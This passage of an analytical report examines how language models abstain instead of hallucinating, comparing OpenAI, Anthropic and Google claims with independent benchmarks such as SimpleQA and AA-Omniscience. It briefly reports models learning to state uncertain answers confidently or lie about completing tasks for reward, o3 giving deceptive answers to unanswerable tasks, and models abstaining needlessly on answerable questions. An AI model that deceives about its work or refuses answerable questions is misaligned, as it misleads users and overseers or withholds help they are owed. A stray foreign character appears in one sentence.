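The team looked for the source of the effect inside OLMo 3 7B with a logit lens, which shows the word probabilities each layer would produce if it were the last. Adding the third option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" mainly in the last eight of the model's 33 layers. The average increase in those layers was 13.9 in a version with supervised fine-tuning, 4.7 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the late layers override a correct answer that the middle layers preserve, and that supervised fine-tuning is mainly responsible.

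The evidence for a late rise in "Unknown" is good, but the evidence for a preserved answer is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. They tracked only the word "Unknown" and did not check whether the middle layers contained the right choice between true and false. For the puzzles where the models abstained, a separate program read the conclusion of their written reasoning and found the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

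### Training models to follow a threshold

Prompts may fail because ordinary training never teaches models what a stated threshold means. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a developer could choose a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%. A general-purpose assistant would have to serve both uses with one model. According to Moon, when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adapt to the penalty, it responded only weakly.

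Moon describes a similar result in Wu and colleagues' work on behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning. Training with the threshold in the prompt left the model's decisions insensitive to it, while applying a threshold to the model's confidence afterward improved its score. But a model trained by He and colleagues responded clearly to a stated accuracy target once they removed GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. The weak responses may therefore reflect the training method more than a limit on what models can learn.

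Moon used supervised fine-tuning to train the final version of OLMo 3 on about 2,300 trivia questions. The training examples stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 and showed the model answering only if its P(True), converted into a realistic probability, was above that threshold. A second run used four thresholds. The table shows the share of test questions answered, and asterisks mark the thresholds used in training. For the last column, the threshold was applied outside the model, by withholding any answer whose converted P(True) was too low.

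| Threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | Threshold applied outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64%* | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31%* | 27%* | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0%* | 0%* | 1% |

After training on two thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although under the rule it should answer at least as many at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this, but that run also used 50% more examples, which could explain part of the improvement. Neither model clearly scored better than always abstaining at 0.75, a threshold that neither had seen in training.

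The learned caution was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, both models answered at most 5% of questions, but they answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

To test whether the model trained on two thresholds had learned anything about its own knowledge, Moon trained a control copy of OLMo 3 on refusals based on a different model's confidence. The copy chose which questions to answer just as well, so OLMo 3 had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were better. Its score at a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, rose from −0.054 before training to 0.088 after, and refusals based on its own confidence worked slightly better than refusals based on another model's. This was a single run on 500 test questions, so it is weak evidence that such training can draw on self-knowledge.

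### Do larger models respond more?

Most of these failures come from small models, and there is some evidence that larger ones do better. In the experiment that supplied the probability, responsiveness rose from 0.15 for Qwen3-8B to 0.46 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.01 to 0.25 between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Larger instruction-tuned models in Google's Gemma family also made fewer needless abstentions when offered the "Unknown" option. All four leading models in the case study abstained more as the threshold rose, whereas Moon detected no increase between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 in any of the four small models tested on similar questions.

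This supports the reply that larger models respond more, but they still fall far short of following the rule. Qwen3-14B responded more to a supplied probability, but this hardly carried over to its own answers. With the added line, its abstention rose by only 3.4 points between 0.5 and 0.9. Moon reports that in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. That is far too often, whereas the four leading models in the case study abstained too little at 75% and 90%. Those four models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

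A good score at one threshold doesn't prove that a model follows it, either. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at a threshold of 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining, and the formula implies that about 88% of the answers it gave were right. But it abstained on 40% of questions at 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9, so its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold and happened to suit 0.75.

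### Selective refusals without threshold-following

A model can ignore the threshold and still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. In Moon's 12 small models, P(True) separated the two with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.83, about the usual range for confidence signals. The models also refused selectively. They got about 47% of questions right when they had to answer them all, but more than 80% of the few they answered when the prompt included the added line.

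The next table compares those choices with an external threshold on P(True), averaged over the 12 models.

| Threshold | Coverage, added line | Accuracy of answers | Coverage, external threshold | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the added line, the models answered about the same small share of questions, with about the same accuracy, at every threshold. The external threshold kept fewer but more accurate answers as the requirement rose. It scored clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it kept more answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be certain, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as always abstaining would.

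So the wording of the prompt largely determined how many questions these models refused, while which questions they refused depended partly on information about their own answers, or at least about difficulty. Other work that Moon summarizes is consistent with this. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty, although applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterward improved their scores. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), leading models made better decisions when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This suggests that models can have these skills without combining them unprompted.

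A developer who needs a particular threshold can apply it outside the model, but this takes some labeled examples. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, treating raw P(True) as a probability gave a score of −0.89, far worse than always abstaining. Using 100 labeled answers to convert P(True) into a probability raised the score to −0.04. The score reached 0.02 with 200 labeled answers and 0.04 with all 2,540.

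## What do OpenAI's 2025 figures on fewer hallucinations show?

Moon could change one line of a prompt and hold everything else fixed, but a developer's announcement usually compares two finished products, which may differ in size, training data and other ways. When OpenAI published the incentive diagnosis in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues illustrated it by comparing two of the company's small reasoning models. On SimpleQA without web access, the older o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly.

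### Two small models

The newer model also answered fewer than half of the questions. The middle rows of this table show what o4-mini's results would have been if it had withheld answers until it answered as few questions as the newer model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| o4-mini, withholding at random | 12% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
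| o4-mini, withholding only wrong answers | 24% | 24% | 52% | 50% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The newer model came close to withholding only wrong answers, and its result is far from random withholding. Assuming the two models could answer the same questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini kept about 92% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. That is good, but within the range of ordinary confidence signals.

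The newer model made fewer errors because it withheld answers, and the ones it withheld were more likely to be wrong than the ones it gave. Random refusals would fit these figures only if the model could answer about 46% of all the questions correctly, nearly twice o4-mini's share. The later *Nature* experiment makes that very unlikely. When instructed not to abstain, GPT-5-mini, which appears to be the same model under its name for developers, answered almost everything and got only 22% right.

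It is harder to tell whether gpt-5-thinking-mini judges its answers better than o4-mini could have. OpenAI says that "strategically guessing when uncertain" raises both accuracy and errors, which assumes that o4-mini had some signal of its uncertainty and guessed anyway. If so, the newer model differs only in guessing less often when uncertain. But o4-mini's signal may also have been poorer. Comparing the models when both answer the same share of questions could settle this. If o4-mini withheld its least consistent answers until it answered 48% of the questions, and then got only about 26% of all the questions wrong, its signal would have been as good as the one behind the newer model's refusals. OpenAI reports no such test in the post.

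o4-mini gained little by guessing. It answered 51 percentage points more of the questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only 2 percentage points more right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, o4-mini would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.04 points.

### The larger models

The figures for the two small models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document published with the GPT-5 models in August 2025. It gives SimpleQA results for seven models. The reasoning models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini replaced o3 and o4-mini, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

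| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 100% | 46% | +8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 95% | 42% | +15 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 48% | 54% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 96% | 54% | −8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 93% | 51% | −1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 42% | 74% | −20 |

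On this test, only the small model's error rate dropped sharply. The rate fell by 49 points from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, but by only 6 points from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and 5 from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. OpenAI likewise reports a "slight improvement in hallucination rate" for gpt-5-thinking and a significant improvement in "abstention behavior" for the small model.

If o3 had withheld 5% of its answers at random, its error rate would have fallen by about 2 points. If it had withheld only wrong answers, the rate would have fallen by 5 points. Well-chosen abstention could therefore account for nearly all of the 6-point difference. The larger models' share of right answers also rose by a point or two, which abstention can't cause, but differences that small may be noise.

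The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, abstained even more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 74% of the answers it did give were wrong. Yet its error rate of 31% was lower than that of every larger model in the table except gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score 20 points below a model that refused every question.

Google researchers independently tested the same pairs of models. Haas and colleagues used SimpleQA Verified. One test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia that five open models had all failed to answer. Another, FACTS Search, gives every model the same search engine and 1,884 questions, most of which need several steps. The table gives the older model's figure first, with error rates and coverage calculated from the published scores.

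| Test | Models | Right | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | 23% → 17% | 74% → 23% | 97% → 40% |
| | o3 → GPT-5 | 52% → 51% | 48% → 44% | 99% → 95% |
| FACTS Parametric | o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | 20% → 16% | 69% → 16% | 89% → 32% |
| | o3 → GPT-5 | 57% → 56% | 41% → 31% | 98% → 87% |
| FACTS Search | o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | 66% → 68% | 27% → 10% | 93% → 78% |
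| | o3 → GPT-5 | 75% → 78% | 18% → 13% | 93% → 91% |

GPT-5 mini's refusals lost it more right answers in Google's tests of answering from memory than in OpenAI's own. It gave about a quarter fewer right answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA Verified and about a fifth fewer on FACTS Parametric, compared with a twelfth fewer in OpenAI's figures. But the refusals were still well chosen, because if it had withheld answers at random, it would have got only about 10% and 7% right on Google's two tests.

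FACTS Parametric also shows a moderate drop in errors for the larger model. GPT-5 answered 11 percentage points fewer of the questions than o3. It got 10 points fewer wrong and about 1 point fewer right, and the難 latter difference is within the margin of error. Cheng and colleagues use the two models to illustrate that plain accuracy rewards guessing, since o3 has higher accuracy but GPT-5 gets a larger share of its attempts right.

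### An unusually bold starting point

The drop in hallucinations looks larger when GPT-5 is compared only with o3 and o4-mini than it would if earlier models were included. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April 2025, reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong, while its predecessor, o1, got 47% right and 16% wrong. o3 had about twice the error rate, but it also answered 92% of the questions instead of 63%, and about two fifths of the additional answers were right. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and said it needed more research to understand the cause.

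On SimpleQA, o1 abstained on about 9% of questions, o3 on none, and gpt-5-thinking on 5%. So some of the caution in the GPT-5 models may be a return to earlier behavior. This would fit the incentive diagnosis if o3's training rewarded guessing more than o1's did, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained either model to check.

Small differences between these models also deserve little weight, because a single model's scores vary between reports. On SimpleQA, o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong in the April card, but 54% and 46% in the August card. That 5-point shift is nearly as large as the difference in error rate between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI notes that comparison figures come from the latest versions of its live models and may differ from the values at launch.

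The default model's gain didn't last either. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version gets 46% of SimpleQA right and 49% wrong, and the October version gets 44% right and 52% wrong. The October figures match the August card's figures for GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced. The update wasn't aimed at factual questions, and the share of questions the model answered hardly changed, so answering more doesn't fully explain the extra errors.

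### Errors in ordinary conversations

In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI said that, with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's and, with reasoning, about 80% less likely than o3's. These were its most prominent claims at launch, and neither was about SimpleQA.

The test behind these figures used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for minor and major errors. The system card gives two measures:

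| Comparison | Share of claims with any error | Share of responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% lower |
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% lower | 78% lower |

The launch figures appear to be the last column, rounded, without the word "major".

Neither measure has a category for abstention. "I don't know" contains no claim to check, so it counts as a response without an error. A response can also avoid errors by being shorter. Suppose that each claim has a chance $e$ of containing a major error, independently of the others, and a response makes $n$ claims. The chance of at least one major error is then

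$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With a per-claim error rate of $e=2\%$, about 18% of ten-claim responses would contain an error, compared with about 10% of five-claim responses. A model could therefore almost halve its share of responses with an error by writing half as much, without making its claims more accurate.

In both comparisons, the response-level figure fell more than the claim-level one. Under the formula, it would have fallen slightly less if responses had contained as many claims as before and major errors had fallen in proportion to all errors. So either the newer models made fewer claims per response, or major errors fell more than minor ones, or errors became more concentrated in a few responses. The number of claims per response would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI's written account of the test doesn't include it.

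The grader is another source of uncertainty. Human reviewers agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to have correctly identified more errors than the reviewers. Its mistakes affect the comparison mainly if it makes them more often on one model's style of writing than on another's.

### Long answers

OpenAI also tested long answers to public prompts from LongFact, which covers objects and concepts in detail, and FActScore, which consists of requests for biographies. The company had o3 list the factual claims in each answer, then search the web and mark each claim as true, false or unsure. Gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse while answering. With browsing on, error rates in OpenAI's chart ranged from 0.6% to 5.7% of claims across five models.

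This measure isn't affected by length alone, because it divides errors by claims. But a model can still improve its rate by leaving out the claims it is least sure of. Chen and colleagues' retrieval reward had this effect on short biographies. OpenAI's models could have got more facts right, left out uncertain claims, or done both.

The grading rules are also lenient toward some forms of abstention. When a model had no web access, OpenAI told the grader to ignore statements such as "no reliable information is available", even if they were false, to avoid penalizing the model for being unable to search. Such a model can therefore avoid being marked wrong by falsely telling the user that nothing is known.

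One of the Google tests shows roughly how much the newer models leave out. Cheng and colleagues asked around 1,500 questions about images and scored each answer separately on whether it included the essential facts and whether it was free of contradictions.

| Models | Answers with the essential facts | Answers without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 | 62% → 60% | 56% → 65% |
| o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | 59% → 59% | 48% → 65% |

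The newer models contradicted the facts much less often, and their answers were almost as complete. They may still have dropped minor details, which the first column doesn't count. On long answers that had to rely on a supplied document, the accuracy score rose from 36% for o3 to 70% for GPT-5, and from 29% to 58% for the small models. A model reading a document doesn't need to remember the facts, so this gain must come from how the models use the text, not from greater knowledge or better search. That may include leaving out claims that the text doesn't support.

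### Could search explain the gain?

Search can remove errors without any abstention. Haas and colleagues found that models scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they could use tools, although the best model got only 55% right from memory. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors from memory. It reports figures for ChatGPT conversations only with browsing enabled, so they combine the effects of browsing and better recall.

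The older models could search too, so access to search can't explain the difference, but the newer ones may search better. In FACTS Search, which gives every model the same search engine, GPT-5 answered correctly more often than o3, answered wrongly about 5 points less often, and abstained only about 2 points more often. At least half of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from better answers. GPT-5 also searched slightly less, with 4.3 searches per question to o3's 4.6.

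With search, GPT-5 mini answered 15 percentage points fewer of the questions than o4-mini but got slightly more right. Its refusals had reduced its number of right answers when it worked from memory, but on balance they did not when it could search. Perhaps it used the search results better than o4-mini did, or perhaps a model can more easily notice that a web page lacks an answer than judge its own memory.

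The gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 on long answers persisted with browsing off, so search doesn't fully explain it. There is no such comparison for the ChatGPT conversations. One can conclude at most that users received fewer errors from a system that differs from the previous one in recall, search, writing and abstention.

### What OpenAI disclosed about training

OpenAI's explanation of the problem in its launch post is similar to the incentive diagnosis. OpenAI says reasoning models may learn to earn a high reward in training by being "overly confident about an uncertain answer" or by lying about having completed a task.

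The system card describes one remedy, in which OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or necessary hardware, some browsing tools returned only error codes, and some questions referred to a missing image. OpenAI therefore rewarded abstention in a leading commercial model, but for impossible tasks rather than for facts the model fails to remember.

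The results were best on tests that resembled this training. When the researchers removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. On AbstentionBench, which covers many more kinds of unanswerable question, the rate of proper abstention rose only from 44% to 53%. The scores measure different things, but the contrast suggests that what the model learned transferred only in part. None of these figures measures how often the model declined tasks it could have done.

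For factual questions, OpenAI says only that reducing hallucinations was one focus of training. It doesn't say whether a wrong answer received a lower reward than an abstention, what confidence threshold the reward implied, or whether the small model was trained differently from the large one. In its September post, OpenAI recommends penalizing confident errors in evaluations, but doesn't say it trained gpt-5-thinking-mini that way. The comparison with o4-mini is therefore consistent with the incentive diagnosis but doesn't test it.

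### Claims about later models

OpenAI's later claims use the same kind of measure. According to Aigazine, a news site, the company reported these error rates for its reasoning models on prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

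According to AINews, OpenAI's headline claim is 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5, and the reduction in responses with a major error is about 21% compared with GPT-5.

The FACTS tests also show GPT-5.1 doing worse than GPT-5, by a much larger margin. It answered about as many questions from memory as GPT-5 did, but got 46% of them wrong, up from 31%. With search, it got 25% wrong, up from 13%. Abstention can't explain this, because coverage barely changed. A different reasoning setting might explain it, since the figures above are for the "Thinking" version and Cheng and colleagues list the model only as GPT-5.1.

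For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) traced the figures through archived copies of the launch page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Within hours they had changed to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had changed back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run. Variation of that size could explain the change from 4.2% to 2%, but the gap between Astra and Sol is larger.

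Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" about this internal test, not even the number of items. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in almost the same general terms as the GPT-5 card and doesn't mention a reward for abstaining. OpenAI published the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for its small models of 2025, so readers can calculate their coverage and risk. The hallucination rate it announced for Astra a year later isn't enough to calculate either.

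## What do other developers' claims and independent tests show?

In 2025 Anthropic also published the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for its Claude models, but it showed them in charts and gave few exact numbers in the text. Google announced exact accuracy scores for its Gemini models but not how often the models abstained. Independent tests provide many of the missing figures.

### Anthropic's system cards

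Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports "meaningful improvements in honesty over previous models". Part of the evidence comes from paid raters, who tried to get false statements out of pairs of models and judged which reply was more honest and accurate. The result is a win rate against Claude Sonnet 4, which does not measure how many false statements the models made or how often they declined to answer.

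Anthropic also tested the model on SimpleQA and on 100Q-Hard, its own set of obscure questions. On SimpleQA, the models answered more questions when they could reason first. Both right and wrong answers increased, but right answers increased by more.

Another of Anthropic's tests bears more directly on the incentive diagnosis. Researchers asked models whether an invented theory existed, and also asked a question that assumed it did. They counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the theory when asked directly but answered the other question as if the theory were real. Such a model has the relevant information but doesn't act on it. A model that accepts the theory both times counts as consistent, so the dishonesty rate can also fall because a model has become worse at recognizing invented theories.

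In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that the model gave more right answers than any earlier Claude model when it reasoned first, with a gain of 11 percentage points on SimpleQA Verified. But wrong answers also tended to increase on that test, and they stayed about the same on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience. Anthropic therefore claims greater knowledge here without claiming fewer errors. Its bar charts allow only rough estimates of coverage and risk, which aren't precise enough to compare how well two models choose which questions to refuse.

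Anthropic says it trains Claude models not to make claims they know to be false, but it does not say how this training scores abstentions. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### Google's claims

In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* launched Gemini 3 Pro and cited its score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified as "great progress on factual accuracy". Because this is an accuracy score, the model got at most 27.9% of the questions wrong, even if it answered all of them. Haas and colleagues' results for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, imply an error rate of about 44%. The newer model made far fewer errors and also got many more questions right, and abstention alone could not have done both.

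A month later, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had cut the error rate by 55% on FACTS Search and by 35% on FACTS Parametric, which tests answering from memory. These percentages match the published scores only if declined questions count as errors along with wrong answers. On FACTS Search, wrong answers alone fell by about 49%, and the rest of the reported improvement came from fewer abstentions.

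The full results from Cheng and colleagues make it possible to calculate coverage and risk for both companies' models.

| Test | Models | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | 63% → 76% | 35% → 22% | 98% → 98% | 36% → 22% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 20% → 29% | 34% → 40% | 55% → 68% | 63% → 58% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 33% → 31% | 37% → 55% | 70% → 86% | 53% → 65% |
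| FACTS Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | 64% → 84% | 24% → 12% | 87% → 96% | 27% → 12% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 66% → 70% | 11% → 8% | 77% → 78% | 14% → 10% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 65% → 73% | 8% → 10% | 73% → 83% | 11% → 12% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered almost everything from memory, as its predecessor had, so its improvement there came from better answers.

The Claude models moved toward answering more. Without search, Opus 4.5 answered 16 percentage points more of the questions than Opus 4.1 did but got slightly fewer right. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own results, though the settings may explain part of the difference. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 needed extended reasoning to do better than Opus 4.1, and Cheng and colleagues don't label their Opus result as using it. With search, about five in six of the extra answers were right.

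With search, the two Sonnet versions answered nearly the same share of questions, but the newer one got about 3 points fewer wrong. Answering less can't explain that, although the figures don't show whether the newer version gave better answers or got better at choosing which questions to refuse.

### Knowledge and guessing in late 2025

Artificial Analysis independently tested more models with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. That rate and the model's accuracy are enough to calculate the other columns in this table.

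| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 85% | 40% | 93% | 43% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 88% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 67% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 38% | 58% |

The figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and the two Claude models come from Jackson and colleagues and their launch article. The Gemini 3 Pro figures are derived from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reported a net score (accuracy minus error rate) of 13 and accuracy 14 points higher than Grok 4's.

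Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong than any other model's in the table. It still had the highest hallucination rate, as it rarely abstained when it couldn't answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku often abstained in such cases and had the lowest hallucination rate, but it answered few questions correctly and had the largest share of wrong answers among those it gave. Someone who reads only the hallucination rate could therefore choose the model whose answers are least reliable.

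GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions and so got about 10 points more wrong. This doesn't prove that Grok 4 has better self-knowledge, because the two models' factual knowledge may differ.

The coverage figures are slightly low because they treat partly correct answers as abstentions. Jackson and colleagues count those answers as attempts and report that the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. That model must be Haiku, since its coverage of 38% is far below the next-lowest attempt rate of 65%. Partly correct answers therefore made up about 4% of Haiku's replies.

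The scores hardly varied when Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models. Larger open models generally had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates, so greater factual knowledge doesn't by itself make a model more likely to say it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to generate and filter the questions could bias the test toward or against related models.

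### The position in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis released a new version with 3,000 questions in October 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives some models' net scores and hallucination rates without stating their accuracy. If $n$ is the net score divided by 100, $a$ the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, then

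$$n = a - h(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{n+h}{1+h}.$$

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%. The next table also uses hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis announced separately for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Risk |
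|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | at most 48% | 2–4% | at most 50% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Maximum | 69% | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% |

Argon's exact accuracy is missing, but its net score was at most 46, the third-place score. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy was at most about 48%. So Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate, answered at most about half of the questions, not counting partly correct replies.

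The October results do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the following month. Without Astra's accuracy, we can't tell from its 59% rate how often it was wrong. If it got 50% of the questions right, about 30% of its replies were wrong and its risk was 37%. If it got 70% right, about 18% were wrong and its risk was 20%.

A trade report gives Carbon a rate of 4.2% after the benchmark update. Artificial Analysis's own page lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, both at high effort, so 11% is the figure to use. The trade report's 4.2% may be Argon's rate.

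Artificial Analysis's pages also contain errors. One from early 2026 listed the reasoning version of Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%. Combined with the model's launch accuracy of 36%, that rate would have given it a net score of 36, above the leader's 33 that spring.

The new version provides one check on whether developers trained their models on the public questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Widespread training on the public questions would have raised the scores on them.

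### Knowing more, guessing less or choosing better

Comparing successive models from one company is a rough test of how errors fell. An asterisk in this table marks results on the newer set of questions.

| Developer | Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 67% | 48% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5* | 65% | 17% | 83% | 50% |
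| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 88% | 81% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 94% | 86% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 38% | 94% | 87% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 77% | 49% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon* | 59% | 5% | 63% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5.5's share of wrong answers was almost half lower than Claude 4.1 Opus's, but its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answered wrongly among those it didn't get right, barely changed and was still about half. It also answered more questions and got many more right, so most of the improvement appears to come from greater knowledge. The questions changed between the two tests, which makes the exact comparison unreliable, but the new set is harder for most models and is therefore unlikely to have created the gain.

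OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 in the same way. In spring 2026 Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 57% and its net score at 20, which means 37% of its replies were wrong. It abstained less than GPT-5, so withholding answers can't explain the drop in wrong replies.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but also answered fewer questions. Before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44, and the third-highest accuracy of any model was 65%. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate models, so its accuracy was at most 65%. It therefore answered at most 21% of the questions incorrectly and at most 86% of them in total. Its knowledge may have grown too, but these figures can't show by how much.

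Google's models showed the clearest change from guessing to abstaining. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, while its accuracy was only one point lower. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld answers at random and answered only 77% of the questions, its accuracy would have fallen to about 46%.

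Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 98% as many right answers as its predecessor and 58% as many wrong ones. If the two models had the same knowledge, these figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70. The refusals were clearly better than random, but an ordinary confidence signal could have produced them. This is what one would expect if Google had taught the model to use a signal it already had, though Google could also have improved the signal or the answers.

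Carbon then abstained more and got slightly more questions right, on a set that is harder for most models. If that set was at least as hard for Carbon, its answers must have improved, because abstaining can't add right answers. Better answers could explain only part of the change, since the share of questions Carbon answered also fell from 77% to 63%.

Anthropic's own tests show a similar pattern for another Claude model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 60.1% right and 12.9% unsure on 100Q-Hard, which leaves 27.0% wrong. The model therefore answered 87% of the questions (its coverage) and got 31% of those wrong (its risk). Claude Opus 4.6 got only 41% of the questions right, so Mythos Preview's answers had improved considerably, regardless of any change in how often it declined to answer.

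### Why two figures aren't enough

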